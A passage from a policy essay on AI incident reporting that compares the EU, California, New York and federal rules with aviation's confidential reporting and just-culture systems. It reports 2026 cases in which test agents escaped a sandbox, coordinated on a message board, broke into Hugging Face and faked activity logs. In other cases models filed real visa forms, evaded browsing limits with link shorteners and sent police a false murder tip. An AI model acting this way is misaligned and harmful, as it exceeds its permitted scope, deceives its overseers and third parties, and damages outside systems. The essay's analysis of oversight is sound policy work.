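The guidance is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. According to lawyers writing in National Law Review, it asks companies to meet their legal reporting duties first, then voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The same lawyers expect courts and insurers to treat it as a benchmark. A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had taken a harder line, declaring that notification by AI companies "is not optional". PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) pointed out that the force's statement did not specify penalties. The force has since asked Emil Michael, a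 senior defence official, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

### Why near misses might be worth reporting

The argument for reporting near misses assumes that they outnumber accidents, so they provide more evidence sooner, and that they share causes with accidents, so the evidence is relevant. If both assumptions hold, studying near misses and removing their causes will prevent some accidents.

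Hardly anyone disputes that near misses are more common than accidents, but the exact ratio is contested. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers repeated his ratio for decades. Critics object that nobody can check it, because his original records have not survived, and that the proportions differ a great deal between industries and types of accident. The argument for reporting near misses requires only that they be more common than accidents, not any fixed ratio.

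The second premise, the common-cause hypothesis, is the one that can fail. In a 2004 paper, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested it on UK railway incidents and found qualified support for it. They also argued that earlier researchers had confused the hypothesis with Heinrich's ratio. Evidence against a fixed ratio does not show whether accidents and near misses have the same causes.

The hypothesis does not hold for every pair of events, though. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving personal injury record as a sign that it was managing the risk of fires and explosions well. Falls and refinery explosions have different causes, so a drop in falls was not evidence that an explosion had become less likely. The near miss at Dulles was much more useful because a second crew misread the same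 clearance on the same approach six weeks later. A good reporting threshold should therefore select near misses by how closely they resemble the accidents it is meant to prevent. Collecting many minor events that don't resemble those accidents could even give false reassurance.

Nobody can yet test the hypothesis properly for AI agents, because there are too few harmful incidents to compare with the harmless ones. The 2026 cases provide only hints. Anthropic's model filed visa forms on a live government website because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also pursuing a goal in a test. In both cases, agents tried to get around the limits of the task, with very different consequences. If that is a shared cause, the visa incident, which did little harm, was a warning of much worse ones.

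The false tip that another Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police looks different from the other two cases, because Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to achieve anything by misleading people. In all three cases, though, a model under test could act on the real internet. Whether the three events share a cause depends on whether one looks at the model or the test. Changing the test is probably the better way to prevent such events, because a developer can cut off internet access in an afternoon, while retraining a model is slow and may not work.

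### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. Some of its agents left their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models and data that other developers share. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. At least two models were involved, one of which OpenAI had not yet released. No injuries have been reported. When OpenAI first admitted its role, it was unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

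California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The officials were clearly right on three of SB 53's four grounds for reporting, because those grounds require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and none appears in the public record.

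The fourth ground, deception of the developer, is much less clear. According to Mission Local, the research nonprofit METR found in an independent report that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Developers use these logs to see what their agents are doing, so faking them sounds a lot like deceiving the developer.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says no report was due because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason omits the law's deception ground. SB 53 does exclude some evaluations, but only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The exclusion arguably doesn't cover an agent that starts faking its logs during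 such a test.

SB 53's remaining condition is that the deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to raise a test score were nowhere near killing 50 people. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and 700 agents had just done both. There is at least a reasonable case for a report. The officials' view also carries less weight as a precedent because Snow spoke more than two weeks before METR published its findings, and he may not have known about the faked logs.

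New York's law, had it been in force, would probably have produced the same argument, because it uses the same four grounds.

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to, because companies sometimes notify regulators as a precaution. But it had good reason to report, because it has signed the EU's Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

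The duty is harder to establish from the text of the AI Act alone. The breach did not kill or injure anyone, and it did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. It could have caused "serious harm to property" if a database or a set of stolen passwords counts as property, which the Act does not settle. If the agents took personal data, taking it might have breached EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and at least one of the models was unreleased. GovAI recommends that reporting regimes explicitly include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

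SB 53 could have been broader. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had also written SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener told Mission Local that he thought SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That seems plausible, although OpenAI could still have disputed how much the breach increased the risk. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened SB 53 before it passed.

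On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. With no reported injuries or catastrophic losses, these breaches would also fail to meet California's first three grounds, and they would meet the fourth only if the models had also deceived Anthropic. Anthropic has signed the EU's Code, under which each breach could fall into the five-day category, depending on how serious it was. All three look like control incidents under the federal guidance, and classifying them that way would not require anyone to decide how close they came to a catastrophe.

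### The visa forms and the murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reviews less serious events. It describes Claude models running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

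In the most widely reported case, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Models under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

The second case took place at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. During a test involving randomly selected websites, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, came across a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. It submitted a message saying "I may have information regarding this case" and claiming to recall somebody near the scene who matched the description, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It left the name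 and contact fields blank. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that a spam filter caught the message before it reached the unit that vets tips.

Neither event would be reportable under any of the three laws. Nobody was hurt, no property was damaged, and the models did not deceive Anthropic. The tip would have deceived the police if they had read it, but the deception ground in California and New York covers only deception of the developer. SB 53 also applies only to incidents involving frontier models. Anthropic does not publish how much computing power it uses for training, so an outsider cannot tell whether Haiku 4.5 is above the threshold for a frontier model. The visa forms and the tip did not lead to any of the outcomes in the EU's definition of a serious incident, and neither looks like a serious cybersecurity breach.

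The tip is a clear example of a near miss. If the police spam filter had let it through, detectives might have spent days looking for a person the model had invented or, worse, questioned somebody who happened to match the description. Anthropic had no way of knowing that the filter would work. The police said that their safeguards limited the impact but "do not diminish the seriousness" of what the model had done, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

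Hoefer argues that the visa forms look a lot like a federal control incident, and he is probably right, because the model was told to work on a practice form and acted on a live one. The forms seem less dangerous, though, since incomplete applications would probably have had no effect. The tip could also qualify if sending made-up evidence to the police breaches an implicit policy of the operator, which it surely does. In both cases, a company could still argue that the action was not "significant".

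The table sets out how each case fares. The New York column assumes that the RAISE Act had already been in force.

| Case | EU, Article 55 | California | New York | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Probably yes under the Code; unclear under the Act alone | No, according to state officials; arguable on deception | As in California | Control incident |
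| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Yes under the Code if the breaches were serious; unclear under the Act alone | No, unless the models deceived Anthropic | As in California | Control incident |
| Anthropic model files visa forms | No | No | No | Probably a control incident |
| Anthropic model sends false tip | No | No | No | Probably a control incident |

The EU's separate duty for high-risk systems would not have covered any of the four events, because it does not yet apply in practice and all four involved models under test rather than products on the market.

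### When the clock starts

The deadlines in these laws start when the developer discovers or confirms an event, not when it happens, so a late discovery delays the report.

| Case | Event | Developer found out | Affected party found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 20 July, 7 to 9 days later | Detected the breach itself and announced it on 16 July |
| False murder tip | 18 July | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October, 9 days after Anthropic |
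| Visa forms | May and August; sources disagree about the year | Late September | 8 October, roughly 8 to 17 days after Anthropic |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's own account, and what counts as "discovery" is open to argument. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. If a regulator had tried to enforce a five-day deadline, it and OpenAI's lawyers could have disagreed by two months about when the five days began.

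The visa case is uncertain because sources disagree on when the 20 applications were submitted. PJ Media cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and 19 to August 2026. Anthropic took more than a year to notice most of them on the first account, and between about three and eight weeks on the second.

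The false tip has the firmest dates. Anthropic took 72 days to find it and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic would have had until 13 October to tell the state, so a report sent on the day it told the police, 81 days after the event, would have been six days early. The same report would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline, which would have expired on 1 October. Even a rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have shortened the 81 days by only nine.

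Shorter deadlines can therefore do little about this kind of delay, which happened mainly because nobody was watching. In aviation, the crew is on board, so an event usually has a witness with a strong personal interest in it, and the NTSB heard about the crash of Flight 514 within 15 minutes. An AI agent can send a message late on a Saturday night in a test that nobody is following, and the only trace may be a transcript that nobody reads. Anthropic found the tip because it had begun reviewing old transcripts in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests and later including less severe cases.

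A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also rewards companies for not looking. Anthropic's review led to bad press that a company that looked less carefully would have avoided. According to Mission Local, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed cases of this kind by September, and it is unlikely that every other developer had nothing to disclose. The obvious remedy is a duty to monitor, which the federal guidance recommends and OpenAI has asked California to add to SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

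OpenAI's wording is an improvement because it covers what a model could do as well as the harm it has done. It would have covered the breaches of Hugging Face and of Anthropic's three organisations. It would probably have missed the visa forms and the murder tip, because neither involved bypassing security or exposing confidential information. It also only requires developers to monitor, so a law would still have to specify when they must report what they find.

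### The case against a low threshold

The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that a low one could overwhelm the people who read the reports. AI agents do a great deal of work and fairly often go slightly beyond their instructions. One of Anthropic's four categories was the use of link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool, which strictly speaking compromises a control that the operator imposed. If every such case had to be reported, California's Office of Emergency Services might have to work through many minor reports before it reached a serious breach.

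It can also be unclear how many incidents to count. The Hugging Face attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and about 700 agents. A sensible rule would treat that as one incident, but a rule based on "uninstructed actions" would need to specify this. The visa forms could count as one incident, two or twenty.

Vague terms make this worse. The federal definition depends on "significant" actions and "implicit" policies, and what it counts as a near miss depends on what was "reasonably foreseeable". Almost any mistake by an agent breaches some implicit policy, since nobody writes down everything an agent should not do. Two honest companies could see the same behaviour in the same test and disagree about whether to report it. That is tolerable in voluntary guidance, but much less so in a law with penalties. A cautious company would report everything and a less scrupulous one would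 find nothing significant, so the careful developer would look more dangerous.

These objections show that a legal duty should not simply copy the federal definition, but they don't justify a threshold so high that no report is required when 700 agents break into another company. Ziosi et al. (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They list how that information is sorted among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years.

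Aviation handles large numbers of reports partly by having two channels. Operators must report accidents and a list of specific serious incidents, while everything else can go to ASRS. The ASRS record suggests that people can handle many trivial reports if sorting them is their job. An AI channel might receive far more reports, particularly if companies automate their reporting, but companies could also group repeated events before sending them.

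AI laws lack aviation's mandatory list of reportable events. The list works because it names events that people can observe, so nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before deciding whether to report. An AI version could start with any case in which an agent, without instructions, gains access to a system outside its developer's control, or submits false or unauthorised information to a public authority. All four of the 2026 cases would qualify, but the link-shortening would qualify only if it led to one of these events. The list would miss an agent that fakes its logs without affecting anything outside the developer's systems, so it would also need an entry for tampering with the developer's own monitoring, without SB 53's extra condition that the tampering show an increased risk of catastrophe.

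## Who reports, and what protects the reporter

A duty to report an event does little if the people who saw it would rather keep quiet. In aviation, the witness is often the person who made the mistake, and admitting it could mean losing their licence. ASRS, NASA's confidential reporting system, exists largely to remove that fear. But it protects individuals, while the AI laws put the duty to report on companies, which have different reasons to keep quiet.

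### One report, from filing to database

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina describes flying through a corner of Class B airspace in California, the zone around a busy airport that pilots need a controller's permission to enter. The controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the message and he thought he had permission. Nothing came of it, but he filed a report because the same mix-up could happen again in worse circumstances.

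A pilot in his position fills in a form online or posts a paper one. The top of the form is an identification strip with the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes the event. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens next:

1. NASA stamps the report with the date it arrived.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much further work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report reveals a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
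3. Staff combine reports of the same event into one record.
4. For the reports they select for full analysis, analysts code the event in a standard vocabulary and may phone the reporter to clear up details.
5. NASA removes everything that could identify the reporter and returns the strip as proof of filing.
6. After a final check of the coding, the record goes into a public database and NASA destroys the original.

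NASA asks for a name only so that an analyst can phone the reporter. An analyst with a report like Accascina's might ask exactly which words he heard and whether he read the clearance back to the controller. Once the analyst has the answers, NASA no longer needs to know who he is.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received 106,087, an average of 8,841 a month, up from 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA said in April 2026 that ASRS generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received only 8,846 in February. Pilots sent 69 percent of February's reports, while controllers sent 266 and mechanics 260.

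Most reports probably never reach step 4. Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that only about 20 percent were fully processed and that the programme's funding had been flat since 1997. That share is an old figure and may have changed, but even a well-run system with expert readers has had to leave most of its reports only partly processed.

### What the FAA waives

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections the agency gives people who report to NASA. One is a regulation that bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from one, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime.

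The second applies when the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, for example from radar. It can then investigate and find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these are true:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot lacked the necessary competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
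- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known of it

The returned strip is that proof. If the FAA had traced the aircraft in Class B airspace to Accascina, he could have shown the strip and kept his licence. But the finding of a violation would have stayed on his record and ruled out another waiver for five years. So pilots can file as many reports as they like but cannot count on the waiver every time.

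NASA does not protect the identity of people who report crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the NTSB, with the names included. Filing with NASA also does not replace any report that the rules already require.

The FAA offers the waiver in a circular that, by its own terms, does not have the force of law, so the agency could withdraw the waiver without asking Congress. Pilots rely on it because the FAA has kept its word for decades. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the confidentiality of ASRS since NASA took charge.

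The FAA made a similar promise in the programme it ran alone in 1975. An early version of its reporting form ruled out disciplinary action over an incident reported within five days. The FAA started that programme on 30 April and signed its agreement with NASA on 15 August. That left little time for its own version to fail, so the switch to NASA doesn't prove that immunity is useless without an independent recipient. But the FAA, which had the most to gain from keeping the reports, evidently did not expect people to trust it.

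There is some evidence that protection changes what people say. Air traffic controllers now have their own programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, which sends copies of its reports to ASRS. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) reported that controllers filed far more reports after it began, and that ASRS officials found the reports more candid and detailed. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the protection from that of easier filing or encouragement from managers.

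### Five kinds of protection

People often run together several protections that do different jobs.

| Protection | What it does | In aviation | For AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The recipient knows who reported and keeps it secret | NASA, until it returns the strip | California keeps incident reports out of public records |
| Anonymity | Nobody can tell who reported | Records in the ASRS database | The internal channel that California requires at large developers |
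| Limited immunity | An authority waives certain penalties for a person who reports in time | The FAA's waiver | None in the EU, California or New York laws |
| Legal privilege | A court cannot order anyone to hand over the document, or use it as evidence | Some investigation material | None specific to incident reports |
| Whistleblower protection | An employer may not punish an employee for reporting wrongdoing | A federal law for airline staff | California's employee rules; the EU's whistleblower directive |

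Limited immunity helps a person who reports their own mistake, such as a mechanic who admits to fitting the wrong part. Whistleblower protection helps a person who accuses somebody else, usually their employer, such as a mechanic whose boss told them to sign off a faulty part.

A confidential report can still end up in court. American courts have disagreed about whether crash victims' lawyers can obtain the reports that airline staff file under Aviation Safety Action Programs. A federal court in Florida shielded such reports in 1997, but one in Kentucky refused to in 2008. ASRS largely avoids the problem because it has no named report to hand over after it destroys the original.

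### Europe's just culture

The European Union wrote its version of these protections into law in Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, which defines "just culture" as one in which front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but in which "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Under this definition, a controller who misjudges the gap between two aircraft on a busy afternoon should be able to say so, but one who turns up drunk is not protected.

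Unlike ASRS, which is voluntary, the EU regulation requires pilots, mechanics, controllers and others to report listed events within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The employer may not penalise staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and must adopt internal rules on how it will apply just culture. Staff who think their employer has violated these protections can complain to a national body.

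Member states must also refrain from taking proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because somebody reported it. The FAA's waiver goes further, since it still protects a pilot whose error the agency discovered itself. But it covers only the FAA's own penalties and does not stop an airline from sacking the pilot.

Neither system's protection covers crimes, and both require someone to decide whether a mistake was honest. That judgment is difficult and is the part of just culture most open to abuse, because an employer that wants to blame someone can call an error gross negligence.

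### When the company is the reporter

Aviation has a separate arrangement for companies that report, which is a closer comparison for the AI laws than ASRS is. According to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009), the FAA wrote that circular to persuade airlines and other certificate holders to disclose their own violations before its inspectors found them. The violation must be inadvertent, and the airline must report it promptly, stop the conduct and, unlike a pilot who files with NASA, agree to a lasting fix that the FAA accepts. In return, the FAA closes the case with a letter instead of a fine.

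The scheme has gone badly wrong at least once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory fuselage inspections on dozens of aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for days before it completed the inspections. The disclosure had become a way of keeping the aircraft in service, which came to light only because two FAA inspectors blew the whistle to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million the following year.

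The AI laws offer companies no such bargain. The closest is a clause in the EU's AI Act that lets national authorities consider, when setting a fine, whether the company itself notified them of the breach. That might reduce the fine, but a company can't count on it when deciding how much to disclose.

### Reporting from inside an AI developer

The engineer running a test, a safety researcher reading old transcripts, a contractor or, quite often, the victim may notice that an AI agent has gone wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that harms from general-purpose models can involve a wide range of affected parties because the models are used in so many settings. Aviation's confidential channel is open to anyone, including people with no connection to the flight. California also accepts reports from the public, but nobody offers the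 people who send them anything like the FAA's waiver.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection. The act protects all employees when they report a violation of SB 53. It protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. Both tiers are part of California's labour code, so they cover only people whose employment contracts come under California law.

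Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and remind staff of their rights in writing every year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), officers and directors must receive summaries every quarter, except any whom the employee has accused. The quarterly summaries could be the most useful requirement, because they make it hard for a board to claim it was not told about a concern.

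Critics mainly object to how few people the law covers. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow" and predicts long and expensive litigation. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Specialists also disagree about what a mistreated employee could win, so an engineer deciding whether to risk their job will struggle to work it out. Greenberg Traurig lists damages for any harm suffered, while Tech Policy Press complains that compensatory damages are missing.

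The false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police shows how little the law covers. If an engineer had found that transcript in August and her manager had told her to forget it, she would have had no violation of SB 53 to report, because the event was not a critical safety incident. She couldn't plausibly have called it a catastrophic risk either, so being a covered employee would not have helped. California's older whistleblower law protects people who reasonably believe they are disclosing a breach of another law, and she could have argued that a false tip to the police was one. She would have needed a lawyer to tell her whether that argument was sound, while a pilot in a comparable position only has to fill in a form.

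Europe has a similar gap. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, but a near miss often doesn't involve a breach.

### Will the reports be thin?

The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that people hold back when they report to a body that can punish them. Applied to AI companies, the argument runs as follows:

1. The company writes the report, and the law sets only a minimum for what goes into it.
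2. Any further detail could help the authority, or somebody suing the company, to show that the company did something wrong.
3. The law offers nothing in return for the further detail.
4. So a well-advised company will send the minimum, and will treat doubtful events as not reportable.

SB 53 allows fines for large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks, but not for simply having an incident. If a large developer reported that its agents escaped because staff had skipped a check promised in its framework, it would give the attorney general a case. Reporting only that "agents exceeded their authorised scope during testing" would avoid this, but it would leave out the detail other developers would most need to know.

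California exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and covered employees' reports from its Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. The exemption removes one reason not to report, but it does not stop the attorney general from reading a report or make the report privileged in a lawsuit.

The first premise holds well in California and less well under the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to supply a root cause analysis. New York's new office can also write rules that require more. Rules can therefore require detail, but a company still chooses how frankly to describe its own failures.

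Aviation's mandatory reports suggest that reporting can work without immunity. Airlines must notify the NTSB of a crash, which is hard to hide, and a brief first notice can be enough because the NTSB's investigators collect the evidence themselves. The AI laws mostly lack this kind of independent investigation, so in California the company's short statement may be all that the state ever learns.

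Penalties for not reporting can supply some of the missing motive, but their effect depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a company thinks an unreported incident has a 10 percent chance of coming to light. California's maximum penalty of $1 million then has an expected cost of $100,000, which is less than a bad week of press coverage could cost a large developer. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the EU's 3 percent cap is $300 million, so the expected cost is up to $30 million. Under these invented but plausible assumptions, the EU's fine might change a company's decision, while California's probably wouldn't. Raising the chance of discovery, for example by protecting employees properly, would make both penalties more effective.

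The other possible answer is to offer companies immunity, which many people find objectionable. Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thought it would be "a hard sell" to lawmakers after the summer's run of escaped AI agents. He also pointed out that controllers and radar can detect an aircraft without any report, while the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. That is true of most of the incidents, but Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it before OpenAI came forward.

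The objection is strong. A pilot who makes an honest mistake has risked their own life along with everyone else's, and waiving the penalty does the public very little harm. An AI company earns money from the activity that caused the incident and can afford to prevent it. If reporting wiped out the penalty, a company might find it cheaper to report the same failure every few months than to fix it. The FAA's scheme for airlines is meant to prevent this by requiring a repair, but the Southwest case shows that the requirement fails when nobody enforces it.

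The better policy is probably to protect individual reporters and keep companies liable. Engineers and researchers could have a penalty waiver like the one for pilots, and a ban on retaliation could cover anyone who reports a near miss, whether or not a law was broken. For companies, an authority could promise not to use a near-miss report as evidence of a breach, while remaining free to act on anything it learned elsewhere. This would copy the FAA's bar on using ASRS reports but not its waiver of penalties. It would not satisfy a lawyer worried about private lawsuits, which only a legislature could restrict.

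Outside researchers need a different protection, because providers' terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which can make it risky to look for flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a safe harbour, under which providers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there was evidence that the researchers had broken the company's rules for such research. The burden on providers would be small, and they could make this promise without waiting for legislation.

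### Why removing names fails among a few developers

De-identification, which means removing whatever would show who sent a report, works in aviation because there are so many possible senders. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026. A record of an airline captain mishearing a clearance near a large airport could be about any of thousands of people.

Suppose eight companies train frontier models, and one files this report with every name removed: "During a hacking test of an unreleased model, several hundred agents left their test environment and broke into a site that hosts other developers' models." If only four of them run hacking tests on that scale, and two of those four had an unreleased model at the time, the report must have come from one of those two. The victim knows which one, and so do both companies, because each knows whether it sent the report.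 Anyone who reads the technology news could guess as well.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale within a company. SB 53's internal reporting channel is anonymous, but if six people worked on a test and one of them objected to it in a meeting, the manager will be able to tell who filed the report.

California will face this problem with its first anonymised annual report in 2027. With two incidents to describe, the Office of Emergency Services could either give enough detail to identify the companies or say almost nothing. It could instead publish the lesson without the event, such as a warning that a certain kind of network filter does not contain agents. Delaying publication or pooling reports from several states would also help, but other developers would lose time or detail they could have used.

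### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most direct attempt to copy ASRS for AI comes from industry. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed a week earlier. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of the kind of system intended.

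According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Believing that the environment was simulated would not excuse a company from reporting. That rule would have applied when Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

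The draft sets this timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the affected organisation |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on the repairs |

A deadline of four business days is much shorter than California's 15 days and a little longer than New York's 72 hours. The duty to tell the victim fills a gap, since Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip.

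Members would have to preserve prompts, logs of each step the agent took, its tool calls, and the permissions and credentials it used as evidence. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that SAFE is modeled on ASRS, and compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder. He was confusing two systems, because ASRS works from written accounts and phone calls and destroys the originals. Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, in which the NTSB takes the evidence and publishes names.

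The mix-up affects the design. ASRS can promise reporters safety because it keeps almost nothing that could be used against them. SAFE would ask companies to preserve all such evidence without any legal protection. Its draft says that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", which TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* takes, probably correctly, to mean that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same logs in court. Preserving the logs is still the right policy, because nobody can work out why an agent misbehaved without them, but companies will notice the legal risk.

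The alliance is betting that they will share anyway, as cybersecurity firms already do with information about attackers. A Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". The comparison is a little generous, because a firm that shares data about an attacker is describing someone else's wrongdoing, while a SAFE report would often describe the sender's own failure. Congress also passed a law in 2015 to shield the sharing of attacker data from lawsuits.

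Accascina also faults SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run the system, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor in control, but Nvidia helped to write it and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, another of the drafters and the victim of the best-known incident. Accascina suggests keeping individual reports confidential and making the lessons public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions, so that companies could not cite safety to hide embarrassing lessons.

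The companies with the most to report are also missing from the alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, and Meta was still absent in October. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Nvidia's Mark Weatherford was asked at a conference in Prague whether members would really share information with rivals. He replied that the alliance's success depended on its participants and that hundreds of companies were waiting to join. Hundreds more members would not make up for the absence of the two developers whose agents did the hacking.

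SAFE does not seem to have started taking reports. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. The alliance remains active under the Linux Foundation, and in December it contributed to a set of tools for testing models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

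## Who investigates, and with what evidence

An authority that receives an incident report learns that something went wrong, but seldom why. The airline that looked into its own crew's near miss at Dulles made no recommendations to the FAA, while the NTSB made 14 after investigating the crash that happened there six weeks later. The comparison is slightly unfair to the airline, because a crash prompts a more thorough investigation than a near miss. But the AI laws leave nearly all of the investigation to the company that had the incident.

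### What makes an investigation independent

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and prosecutors can still pursue blame in separate proceedings. Witnesses therefore have less to fear from the investigation, and investigators have no reason to stop once they have found somebody at fault. The Dulles investigators, for example, looked beyond the captain's misjudgment of a number on his chart.

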